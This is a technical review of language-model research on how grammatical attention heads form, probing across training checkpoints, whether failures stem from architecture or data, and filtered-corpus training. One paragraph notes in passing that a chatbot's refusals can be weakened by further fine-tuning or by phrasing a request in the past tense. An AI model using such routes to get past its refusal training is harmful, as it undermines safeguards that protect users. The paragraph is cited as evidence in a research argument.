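It is harder to rule out that the penalty reduces attention to nearby words in general. Grammatically related words are often neighbours. In the data of Clark and colleagues, always choosing the next word finds the right noun for 68.3% of adjectives. A penalty on attention between related words therefore also discourages attention to neighbours, and Chen and colleagues found that their suppressed models did attend less to nearby words. This could account for some of the loss in grammatical ability. A suitable control would penalise attention between *unrelated* words that are equally far apart, but Chen and colleagues do not include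 one. Elazar and colleagues used a similar control when they deleted random directions from BERT's activations for comparison.

Other structures may form at the same time. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied next-word prediction models, including small GPT-2 models they trained themselves. In these models, grammatical heads emerge in the same short period as *induction heads*, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what came next the last time. Any change after this period could therefore be due to either kind of head.

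Aoyama and Wilcox wanted to explain why language models predict human reading times best early in training and then get worse. In most of their data, the peak coincided with the formation of specialised heads. Removing single heads from saved checkpoints gave mixed results. In one small model, removing the heads that did most of the copying tended to improve the fit to human readers, but this did not hold across models and texts. Suppressing the formation of specialised heads during training did reduce the later decline. They conclude that the formation of these heads changes what the model learns afterwards, which removing a head from a saved checkpoint cannot undo.

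A second intervention that works differently can help, since it is unlikely to have the same side effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one for induction heads, which normally need two layers. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture, without penalising anything, so that the mechanism could form within one layer. One-layer models then learned to use earlier context in a way they otherwise never do. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for grammatical heads.

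### By-products and leftovers

Naomi Saphra, who worked on the suppression experiment, uses it in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* to classify evidence about neural networks. The prinia is an African bird, and each female lays eggs with unique markings. The markings help her recognise eggs that a cuckoo finch has slipped into her nest, but European scientists assumed they were camouflage. The camouflage theory rested on looking at eggs, while several kinds of evidence supported the recognition theory. For example, when birds spread to islands without such parasites, their eggs gradually lose their elaborate markings.

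Saphra separates observational evidence, correlational evidence (from natural variation between models) and causal evidence (from interventions). Each can come from finished models or from their development. The evidence on attention heads falls into place as follows:

| Evidence | From finished models | From development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Clark and colleagues: heads match grammatical relations | Chen and colleagues: heads appear just before grammar improves |
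| Correlational | Chen and colleagues: no link with grammar across 25 seeds | Aoyama and Wilcox: when heads form later, the fit to reading times peaks later |
| Causal | Voita and colleagues: pruning removes grammatical heads last | Chen and colleagues: suppressing heads leaves grammar poor |

Saphra's own account includes no correlational evidence from development. Aoyama and Wilcox's result is evidence of that kind, although it concerns reading times rather than grammar.

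The classification matters because observing a finished model can pick out a structure that never did anything useful. Evolutionary biologists call such by-products *spandrels*, and the human chin may be one. Intervening on the finished model gives better evidence, but it can mislead when a structure is *vestigial*, or left over from an earlier stage, like the human tailbone. Suppose a model relies on some heads early in training and later develops a better method. The old heads may still feed into the rest of the network, which has adapted to their output. Removing them then does damage even though the model no longer relies on what they compute. An intervention can also make a structure seem unimportant because it is useless in the finished model, even though the model could not have developed without it.

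Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. Saphra explains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that preventing these neurons from forming during training improves performance, even though they seem to be how the network recognises cats. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that identified the neurons as a remnant of early training.

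The suppression experiment makes it unlikely that grammatical heads are a by-product, though the doubts about nearby words still apply. It doesn't show that a finished BERT still uses them. The penalty was applied from the start of training, so poor grammar could mean that BERT needs the heads to *learn* grammar, to *apply* it, or both. Chen and colleagues could have separated these possibilities by introducing the penalty only after BLiMP scores had risen, but all of their temporary penalties came at the start. Intervening on the finished model is still the more direct test of whether it uses the heads.

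### Probing across checkpoints

Most researchers lack the resources to retrain a model for every structure they find. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra suggests that they instead make a habit of repeating any analysis of a finished model on several of its earlier checkpoints, which takes fewer resources. She accepts that some claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no evidence from earlier in training, and that causal claims need interventions.

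In an early large study of this kind, *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for a million steps and probed about 62 checkpoints. For linguistic properties such as parts of speech, 97% of the probes' overall improvement came in the first fifth of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. It learned little on many reasoning tests, and its score on one, which asked whether something is always or never true, was highest before training began. These reasoning results are weak evidence about today's far more capable models, but the study showed that a model can learn different kinds of knowledge at very different points in training. When the researchers changed the training text, the order stayed largely the same, but the speed changed.

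Researchers have recently tested whether a probe can find an ability before the model shows it. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small transformers on tasks such as addition, sorting and reversing a string of digits. At the last checkpoint before a model reached 50% accuracy on a task, Billa trained a linear probe to read the correct output from its activations. In one model, the probe got 70% of the output right on string reversal, while the model never produced a correct answer.

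The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is smaller than it looks, because the probe is scored on each character and the model only on complete answers. If errors were independent, a 70% chance of getting each of five digits right would give a fully correct answer only 17% of the time. In another task, the model compares two numbers and spells out a word such as GREATER. The later letters follow from the first, so a probe that missed the first letter half the time but got the rest right would still score about 90%. Billa's probes scored 94–97% on this task, and Billa notes that they can do well on it even when the model's weights are random. The activations may well contain useful information before the model can use it, but a fair comparison would score the probe and the model in the same way.

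Billa also proposes a possible early sign of new abilities. Early in training, a model's activations on a task collapse into a few dimensions and then spread out again, and on hard tasks this always happened before the model succeeded. In a language model with 2.8 billion weights, it happened about 49,000 steps before the ability to do a logical deduction task emerged. But the same collapse and recovery took place in a smaller model whose score on that task peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%, so the pattern isn't much use as a warning that an ability will follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers found nearly all such signs by looking back at runs whose outcome they already knew.

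Probes can also stop being informative long before training ends. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. The probe had to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". It reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed there.

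To see whether the model was still changing after the probe's accuracy had levelled off, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to push accuracy below 60%. A representation is *fragile* if a little noise is enough. At first this measure exaggerated both the later change and the difference between layers, and the late layers seemed 7 to 15 times as robust as the early ones. Activations in the late layers are about eight times as large, so the same noise disturbs them less. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of the activations, the ratio fell to about 2 and most of the later change disappeared.

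Comparisons within a layer avoid this problem, and there the measure did show a difference. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the model on three kinds of text, and probe accuracy was almost the same each time (74–75%). But the model trained on bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong" tolerated less noise on average (5.63) than the other two (6.94 and 7.38). A flat accuracy curve therefore doesn't prove that a representation has stopped changing, although a new measure needs its own controls before it can show that the representation is still changing.

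### The case for studying training, and a reply

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI research relies too heavily on fixing problems after training, much as film-makers "fix it in post". When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model. Training a finished chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is similarly brittle. Further fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the refusals, and so can phrasing a request in the past tense.

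Biderman and colleagues would judge progress by whether researchers can predict the outcome of a training run, redirect a run that is going wrong and, eventually, design training to produce chosen properties. Researchers can already predict a model's overall loss well, but they can't yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise. Design is further off. For example, a developer might want an image generator's pictures of a profession to include the same share of women as the profession itself. Matching that share in the training pictures isn't enough, and no known training method produces the desired result. Biderman and colleagues think that only an account of the training process can solve such problems, and that it would apply to every model the process produces.

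They accept that explaining why a finished model gave a particular output has some use, for instance in product assurance and compliance, but consider it limited as science. Someone responsible for a deployed model could reply that this is exactly the knowledge they need. Suppose a company uses a BERT model to check the grammar of its letters. It needs to know how often this particular model misses an error in letters like its own. It can find that out by testing the model, but not from knowing how grammatical heads usually form, especially as this model's training may have been unusual. If the company wants to remove some heads to save computation, it should remove them and test again, and keep any head the model breaks without, even one left over from early training.

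The reply seems right about decisions that concern a single model. But tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, and the failed refusals show how much that can leave out. Biderman and colleagues present the study of training as a supplement to testing and repairing deployed models. So far it offers such a company little, because according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* no published system yet combines monitoring a large training run with correcting it along the way. The company may not be able to study training anyway. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that developers rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.

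## When a trained model fails, is the architecture or the data at fault?

Language models still get some grammatical patterns wrong after training on trillions of tokens, so the architecture may seem unable to learn them. The table gives the scores, in per cent, that Renduchintala and Bhatia collected for four such BLiMP paradigms, with an example sentence pair for each.

| Correct | Incorrect | GPT-2 Small, 100 million tokens | GPT-2 Small, 10 billion tokens | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
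|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guests who Anna had invited have ever complained | The guests who only Anna had invited have ever complained | 20.9 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 63.8 |
| It's herself that Anna blames | It's herself that blames Anna | 37.2 | 36.2 | 55.0 | 49.6 |
| Every dog is there barking | There is every dog barking | 23.4 | 23.2 | 62.3 | 57.6 |
| Who has Tom's teasing Anna annoyed? | Who has Tom's teasing annoyed Anna? | 40.4 | 44.5 | 56.4 | 49.9 |

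The Llama-3 models were trained on about 150,000 times as much text as the first GPT-2, yet the larger one performs at chance on two of the four paradigms. More text can even lower accuracy, as in the 10-billion-token run, where GPT-2's accuracy on the *herself* paradigm rose early and then fell.

Comparisons between published models also seem to implicate the architecture, but they leave the role of the data uncertain. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, fitted a regression to 134 average BLiMP scores. Models that read only from left to right scored 9.1 points lower than models that use the words on both sides of each position, while an extra trillion training tokens was associated with a gain of about two points. However, the largest models in the review, which had also trained on the most text, all read from left to right, so the effects of architecture and amount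 of training text are hard to separate. A trillion tokens of web text may also contain very few examples of a rare pattern, so a model can train on all of it and still lack the data it needs to learn that pattern.

### Adding data as a diagnostic

A more direct check is to train the model on examples of the pattern and see whether the failure goes away. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used this to interpret failures on challenge tests, which are designed to expose models' weaknesses. They fine-tuned each failing model on a few examples from the challenge test, then measured it on both that test and the original one. If the model came to do as well on the challenge test as on the original, they blamed gaps in the original training data. If it didn't improve on the challenge test, they blamed the model. If it got worse on the original test, they suspected that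 the two tests rewarded different things.

All three outcomes occurred in models that judge whether one sentence implies another. One test added the phrase "and false is not true" to sentences, and training on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for one model. Misspelled words remained a problem even for a version that processed words letter by letter. On a test of numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap but lowered the original score. That model had probably not learned arithmetic, because three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on the test.

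A model that fails to improve is weak evidence against its architecture, since a few examples at the end of training may simply come too late. Renduchintala and Bhatia therefore added their examples to the pretraining text. (The opposite experiment, removing every example of a pattern, asks whether a model can infer it from others.)

They took the nine paradigms on which GPT-2 Small did worst after training on 100 million tokens of web text. For each paradigm, they had a large language model write documents in many genres, from legal notices to poetry, each with at least one sentence that fitted a template for the target pattern. They replaced 1% of the corpus with these documents and trained GPT-2 Small again with the same settings. The added million tokens contained only about 3,000 target sentences, though training went through the corpus 20 times. They also trained a control model with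 random synthetic text, and models with 0.01% and 0.1% targeted text.

| Correct sentence | Original corpus | Random text, 1% | Targeted, 0.01% | Targeted, 0.1% | Targeted, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guests who Anna had invited have ever complained | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| Every dog is there barking | 23.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| Anna knows what the man that left bought | 23.8 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 |
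| Has Tom ever complained? | 30.8 | 25.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| It's herself that Anna blames | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| Who has Tom's teasing Anna annoyed? | 40.4 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 52.2 |
| Anna has read whose book? | 45.3 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 63.2 |
| Whose books did Anna buy and Tom sell? | 46.5 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| The actors who admire Anna blame themselves | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

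With 1% targeted text, every score rose except the last of the nine, which BLiMP calls principle_A_c_command. The largest gain was in the first row, only_npi_scope. Of the eight scores that rose, only four ended clearly above chance (50%), while two were too close to it to tell and two remained below it.

The smallest amount of targeted text contained about 30 target sentences, which the model saw 20 times each. Even that raised the score on the *herself* paradigm from 37.2% to 72.3%. Results on other paradigms were less steady. On *Every dog is there barking*, 0.01% targeted text left the model worse than the original, and on the *only* paradigm, 0.1% helped less than 0.01%.

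### How far the gains support the data explanation

Renduchintala and Bhatia report one score per condition, with no error bars and no mention of how many seeds they ran. This matters because their scores can change a lot for no obvious reason. On another BLiMP paradigm, which contrasts sentences like "Only Tom has ever complained" and "Even Tom has ever complained", the original model scored 55.1%, while the model trained with added sentences like "Anna has read whose book?" scored 97.1%.

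Their detailed results offer a partial substitute for repeated runs. They tested eleven models on every paradigm (the original, the random control and the nine models with 1% targeted text). On each of the eight paradigms that improved, the model whose added text targeted that paradigm scored highest. By chance, this would happen about once in 11 times for one paradigm and almost never for all eight. The overall effect is convincing, but some individual gains are not. For example, the score of 52.2% for *Who has Tom's teasing Anna annoyed?* is only 2.7 points above the best score from a model with a different target.

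Comparison with models trained on text aimed at other patterns also helps interpret the dose results. The score on the *only* paradigm rose to 41.9% with 0.01% targeted text, but this is little evidence that the targeted text helped, because text aimed at a different pattern raised the score to 45.4%. On the *herself* paradigm, no model with a different target scored above 50.8%, so the 30 targeted sentences probably did cause the jump to 72.3%.

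It is less clear what the model learned from those sentences. They followed the test's template, so each began with something like "It's herself that" and continued with a noun. A model can pass by learning only that a noun is likelier than a verb in that position, without learning whom *herself* refers to. A model that had learned the general rule might also do better on other sentences with reflexive pronouns, such as *The actors who admire Anna blame themselves*. The model trained on the template sentences scored 49.9% on these, compared with 49.0% for the original model.

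Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of transfer in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*. Linguists treat "It is these snacks that Mary bought", "These snacks, Mary bought" and "I know what Mary bought" as cases of one relation, in which an earlier phrase serves as the missing object of *bought*. Howitt and colleagues added sentences of the first kind to an LSTM's training data and tested it on the others, then did the same with the second kind. They concluded that the network relied on surface properties of each construction rather than a shared rule. The result may not carry over from an LSTM to GPT-2, but it shows that a network can improve on a pattern without learning the rule behind it.

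Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that a shortage of data is the main bottleneck for eight of the nine paradigms. Their experiment shows that GPT-2 Small can learn to pass several tests that it failed after ordinary training. It beat Llama-3 70B on the *herself* paradigm, by 78.9% to 49.6%, so the larger model's failure doesn't show that transformers can't pass that test. But even if more data fixes a failure, a shortage of data may not have caused it. Renduchintala and Bhatia did not count how often the patterns occur in their web text, which they say is hard to do. They also acknowledge that they tested only one small architecture and that another might learn more or less from the same few examples.

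*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) trained different kinds of model on the same text and tested them on patterns that the text contained no direct examples of. Averaged over three seeds, the transformers' scores were above chance after 10 million words, while LSTMs needed at least 50 million to score above chance consistently. This is some evidence that the architecture and the data can both be at fault, since a model may fail because it has too little data for its architecture.

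The failure on *The actors who admire Anna blame themselves* doesn't show a limit of the architecture either. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the pattern is hard because *Anna* is closer to the pronoun than *actors* is, and that the model may need more examples. Their template may also contribute, because it doesn't require the two nouns to differ in gender or number. It allows sentences like "The boy who saw the man hurt himself", where the pronoun fits both nouns, so the model can't learn from them which noun determines the pronoun.

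### When the test is at fault

A low score can also come from bad test sentences. In "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", *who* fills two gaps, one after *about* and one after *amuse*. Linguists call the first a parasitic gap. Lan, Chemla and Katzir found that GPT-2 preferred the correct continuation in only 5.6% of such sentences, and took this as evidence that people need some innate knowledge to learn the pattern.

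Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, examined the test sentences. Many contained phrases like "John's talking to", where *John's* could also mean "John is". Removing these raised the score only to 7.0%. They then made ten new sets of sentences with a simpler structure, and GPT-2 got six right. Ten sets are too few for a reliable estimate, and most of any real difference must come from something other than the ambiguity, which explained so little. According to Howitt and colleagues, Lan and colleagues could also repair a model's failure by adding examples of the pattern to its training data. A successful repair therefore doesn't rule out a problem with the test.

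### Errors that form early and persist

A model might also have an adequate architecture and enough examples, but go wrong early in training and fail to recover. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, looked for this in a 125-million-weight version of Meta's OPT, a transformer similar in size to GPT-2 Small. They trained it on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP at many checkpoints. For each paradigm they compared how predictable the model found the correct and incorrect sentences, averaged over the first 30% of checkpoints and over the last 30%:

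| Early preference | Late preference | Paradigms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 34 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 9 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 24 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 0 |

Manna and colleagues report that most of these preferences formed around steps 5,000 to 7,000 of a 30,800-step run. The 24 persistent errors include eight of the nine paradigms that Renduchintala and Bhatia targeted, which suggests that those failures were not specific to one training run or corpus.

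To explain the errors, Manna and colleagues propose that early in training the model predicts each word mainly from the one before it:

*p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ≈ p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁)*

Relying on word pairs misleads the model when the incorrect sentence contains more common pairs. For example, BLiMP pairs the correct sentence "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the incorrect "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large corpus of American English, *is about* occurs 649 times as often as *is irritating*. Judged by word pairs alone, the incorrect sentence is far more predictable, with a perplexity of 96 compared with 1,351 for the correct one (lower perplexity means more predictable). It is wrong because it lacks an object at the end, and whether the object can be left out depends on a word several positions earlier. Manna and colleagues suggest that by the time the model can use such distant information,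 the mistaken preference has become hard to undo.

They checked this idea by judging each paradigm by eye. Of the 24 persistent errors, they set aside five in which the model's preference was weak and five in which the test sentences were poorly matched. One of these was the paradigm behind *Every dog is there barking*, whose correct sentences they found very strange. In 12 of the other 14, word pairs favoured the incorrect sentences. They could judge 30 of the 34 paradigms with correct preferences, and word pairs favoured the correct sentences in all 30. The match is impressive, but they knew the model's answers when judging. At the time of writing, they were still building a word-pair model for a proper test.

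There are stronger reasons to doubt that the model was *stuck*. The study used a single seed, and the model recovered from an early error on nine paradigms. The paper also lists 32,000 steps of warm-up, the phase in which the learning rate gradually rises. If that figure is correct, the run ended before the warm-up did, and the errors may have persisted because the model had not trained for long enough. GPT-2's scores on the *herself* paradigm also fit the account poorly, because they rose before they fell.

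The experiment with added text can't show whether the model failed because of a lack of data or an early error, because the new sentences were in the corpus from the start. They may have helped by offsetting misleading word pairs before the wrong preference formed. Adding the same sentences only after step 7,000 would be more informative. If they helped just as much, early errors would not be the main obstacle.

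### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

A model may fail even though it has the information it needs. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) tested whether this explained BERT's errors on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". If BERT represented the relevant grammar but had not learned to use it for this task, training on a few examples of one construction should also help with others. It did in some cases but not all, so BERT seems to have lacked some of the grammatical information and not learned to use some of what it had.

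Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied the same problem with facts. They invented 100,000 people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each person and trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on only these biographies. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half.

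When trained on one biography per person, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when Allen-Zhu and Li trained it on five biographies per person, with the same facts reworded and reordered. It was 41% when the five versions differed only in wording and 70% when they differed only in order. A larger model, with 682 million weights, still failed after 1,350 passes through the text with one biography per person. Changing the training data *D* therefore raised accuracy where a larger model and more repetition had not.

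Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the two models a biography and probed its activations at various points in the text for facts such as the employer. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe's accuracy for the employer was about 2%, close to guessing, until just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model seemed to have tied the employer to the preceding details and not to the person, so a question containing only the name gave it too little information. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe predicted all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared. The accuracy of a second probe, which used only the person's name as input, closely tracked how well each model answered questions.

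The probes located the facts, but only the comparison between training sets showed why they ended up there. Training text can fix a failure without mentioning the facts the model failed on. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy for people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. When they instead mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy for the other half was 86.6% with only one biography each.

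The kind of model also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li changed GPT-2 to use the words on both sides of a hidden word and trained it like BERT, to fill in the hidden words. It did well on birth dates and subjects of study but had trouble with the other facts, even with varied biographies. *D* stayed fixed, so the difference from the original GPT-2 came from the change in architecture and training task.

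Larger models have similar trouble with real text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama-2 70B on Wikipedia articles about recent films until it had nearly memorised them. After the usual fine-tuning on questions, it answered 46.4% of test questions correctly, compared with 62.7% when it was trained on questions before the articles. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts in a benchmark, and many of their errors were failures to recall stored facts. The models recalled some of these facts when allowed to reason before answering.

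Varied wording has had a much smaller effect in larger models. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained existing models with 1 to 32 billion weights on recent research papers, court opinions and medical cases. Paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion weights, and only when each training step used a small batch of text. Rewriting the documents as textbook chapters, blog posts and questions with answers helped more, especially in the larger models. They also resumed the original pretraining of a 7-billion-weight model. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents was 37.2% with repeated originals, 37.5% with paraphrases and 42.3% with the new formats alone.

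Allen-Zhu and Li, who used small batches, found large gains from paraphrases, while another team with much larger batches found that paraphrases did harm. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to batch size. That can't be the whole explanation, because paraphrases slightly harmed Lee and colleagues' own 1-billion-weight model, yet helped Allen-Zhu and Li's, which was smaller still. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained from scratch, on nothing but biographies, for hundreds of passes. The training recipe *T* can therefore determine whether a change in the data helps, and researchers who vary only *A* and *D* may mistake an effect of *T* for an effect of either one.

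## What can a model learn when the direct evidence is removed?

Adding examples of a pattern can show whether a failing model lacked data. When a model succeeds, researchers can ask whether it needed examples of the pattern at all. Text that contains the pattern is *direct evidence* for it, and text that lacks the pattern but might let a learner infer it is *indirect evidence*. In *filtered-corpus training*, researchers delete the direct evidence from a corpus, train a model on the rest and test whether it has learned the pattern anyway.

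### How filtered-corpus training works

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) used this method to study phrases like "a beautiful five days". English normally puts *a* before a singular noun and a number before an adjective. These phrases break both patterns, yet speakers accept them. Llama-2 7B also handles them well, scoring 83% on the paper's test. But its training text isn't public, so nobody outside Meta knows how many such phrases it contains.

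Misra and Mahowald therefore trained their own transformers on a 100-million-word corpus that they could search. They looked for every sequence of *a* or *an* followed by an adjective, a number and a plural noun, and found 2,448 examples in 11.5 million utterances. To see how many they had missed, they ran a much looser search and checked its results by hand. The original search had found 17 of the 18 genuine examples in their final sample. They deleted the 2,448 examples, added other text from the corpus to restore its original length, and trained models on the full and filtered versions with three seeds each.

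If *X* is the set of deleted examples, the effect of the direct evidence is

*M(T(A, D, s)) − M(T(A, D without X, s))*

The second term is also informative by itself, because it shows how far the model gets on indirect evidence alone.

The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the training text. A model passed an item only if it scored the phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". The score of a phrase *C* was

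*(1/|C|) log [ p(C | preceding words) / u(C) ]*

where |*C*| is the phrase's length, *p* is the model's probability and *u* is the probability based only on how common each word is in that model's corpus. Dividing by *u* keeps the filter from affecting the result merely by making some words rarer.

The models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and the filtered models passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent 50-50 guesses. But all four comparisons involve the same correct phrase, so a model that scored the five versions at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time, still well below the filtered models' 47%. Simple models that predict each word from at most the three words before it scored 0%.

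The search may have left some examples in the corpus. To test whether this could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald trained a model on text that contained 300 phrases in an impossible word order, as if a filter for that order had missed them. The model did hardly any better on the impossible order than a model that had never seen it. A sample of 18 is too small to rule out that the search missed more than 300 examples, but missing roughly 300 doesn't seem to matter much.

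In another version of the corpus, the researchers replaced all the examples with phrases like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on it passed 37% of the tests for this order, which they had seen, and about 43% of the tests for the real English order, which they had not. The rest of the corpus apparently provides support for the real order that it doesn't provide for the invented one.

### Where the indirect evidence comes from

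Misra and Mahowald guessed which other phrases might help a model learn the target phrases, removed those as well and trained again. Like the target phrases, "a few days" and "Five miles is a long way to go" treat a plural amount as a single thing. Removing sentences like these made the unseen test phrases 36.5% less likely on average. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars", which look more similar to the target, had almost no effect. The loss of text doesn't explain the results, because removing a larger amount at random did less harm.

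Simple word-order frequencies were also important. Adjectives follow *a* or *an* about 15 times as often as numbers do, which favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". Evening out the two frequencies had one of the largest effects, and it also strongly affected a simple model that used only the previous three words. The filtered models' success therefore seems to come from both an abstract similarity between constructions and ordinary word-order statistics. Removing the related phrases did less damage when the corpus still contained the target phrases.

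This approach can only test sources of evidence that somebody thinks of. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for such sources automatically in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They built on work by Patil and colleagues (2024), who filtered 15 grammatical patterns, one at a time, out of an 83-million-word Wikipedia corpus. Removing all the direct evidence for a pattern generally reduced a model's BLiMP score on that pattern only modestly. This implied that models learned much of each pattern from indirect evidence, but it didn't show which sentences supplied that evidence.

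Dai and colleagues used *influence functions*, which estimate how a model would change if one sentence had been missing from its training data. Let *f* be the model's error on a set of minimal pairs, and let *N* be the number of training sentences. Then

*f(trained without sentence i) − f(trained on everything) ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ*

Here *gᵢ* measures how the model's error on sentence *i* changes with each weight, and *q* measures the same for its error on the minimal pairs. *H* describes how the average training error curves around the final weights. A sentence scores high when the weight changes that help the model predict it also help with the pairs. The estimate is rough for neural networks, partly because *H* is too large to compute exactly, so Dai and colleagues checked it by retraining.

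For each pattern, they deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) that the filter had not classed as direct evidence. They then retrained a 67-million-weight transformer with the same initial weights and data order. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting the random ones for all 15 patterns and all five sets of initial weights. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to the pattern. Deleting a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for deleting another pattern's.

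The influential sentences often shared part of the target's structure. In one test pair, the sentence "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate" ended in either *themselves* or *itself*. One of the sentences that helped was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun that agrees with the subject but no clause between the two. For the 11 patterns where Dai and colleagues could measure this, the indirect evidence met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

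Some of this evidence is indirect only in a narrow sense. The filter for agreement between words like *those* and their nouns removed the construction only when the noun was on BLiMP's word list. "It is not positioned to compete with those products" therefore counted as indirect evidence for preferring "this sketch" to "this sketches". A model that passes after such filtering has extended a pattern in its training data to new words, which is much easier than inferring a pattern absent from that data. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters missed.

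The largest losses tended to occur on patterns that the models had barely learned even from the full corpus. An exception was a pattern involving *only*, on which the models had scored 82%. Removing the direct evidence lowered that score by 42 points more than random deletion did. A good score can evidently depend on a small part of the training corpus.

### When filtering removes the ability

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that removing direct evidence had much larger effects. They trained GPT-2 models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with and without four grammatical patterns. In models trained on 1.3 billion tokens or more, filtering out the patterns reduced accuracy to about chance or below on three of the four.

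The table gives their results for two of these. *Negative polarity items* are expressions like *ever* and *anymore* that need a suitable context, such as the negation in "I'm not playing anymore". *Islands* are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. For example, "What did the girl see whether he likes?" is ungrammatical because *what* has been moved out of the clause beginning with *whether*, which is an island.

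| Training tokens | Polarity items, full text | Polarity items, filtered | Question-word islands, full text | Question-word islands, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 34.0% | 18.0% | 21.8% | 12.6% |
| 130 million | 41.0% | 26.0% | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.0% | 46.0% | 39.3% | 27.8% |
| 5.6 billion | 86.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% | 44.5% |

The result for polarity items is more convincing than the island result, because even the full model only just exceeded chance on islands. When trained on the most text, the full model clearly learned polarity items and the filtered model did not. The gap was 32 points, which is too large to be explained by the small test set of 100 pairs. The filtered model still learned the fourth pattern, which allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples, and the pattern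 was easy to learn anyway. They used only one seed per condition.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Patil and colleagues, whose 15 patterns also included polarity items. One difference is how much the filters removed. Patil and colleagues filtered polarity items with *only*, in questions and with negation separately, so each filtered model could still learn about these words from the other two contexts. Sindlinger and colleagues treated polarity items in suitable contexts as a single pattern and filtered them out together, which leaves a model with far less evidence about where *ever* can appear.

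They had also chosen four patterns that seemed likely to depend on specific examples, to test whether influence functions could find those examples, so their results are a poor guide to the average effect of filtering. The effect also depends on the amount of training text. A model that has learned little from direct evidence loses little when that evidence is removed. With 68 million tokens, about the scale Patil and colleagues used, filtering raised accuracy on reflexive pronouns by 3.6 points.

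The disagreement is also partly about emphasis. Misra and Mahowald's filtered models stayed well above chance but lost about a third of the original accuracy, so direct evidence helped a great deal but was not necessary for partial success.

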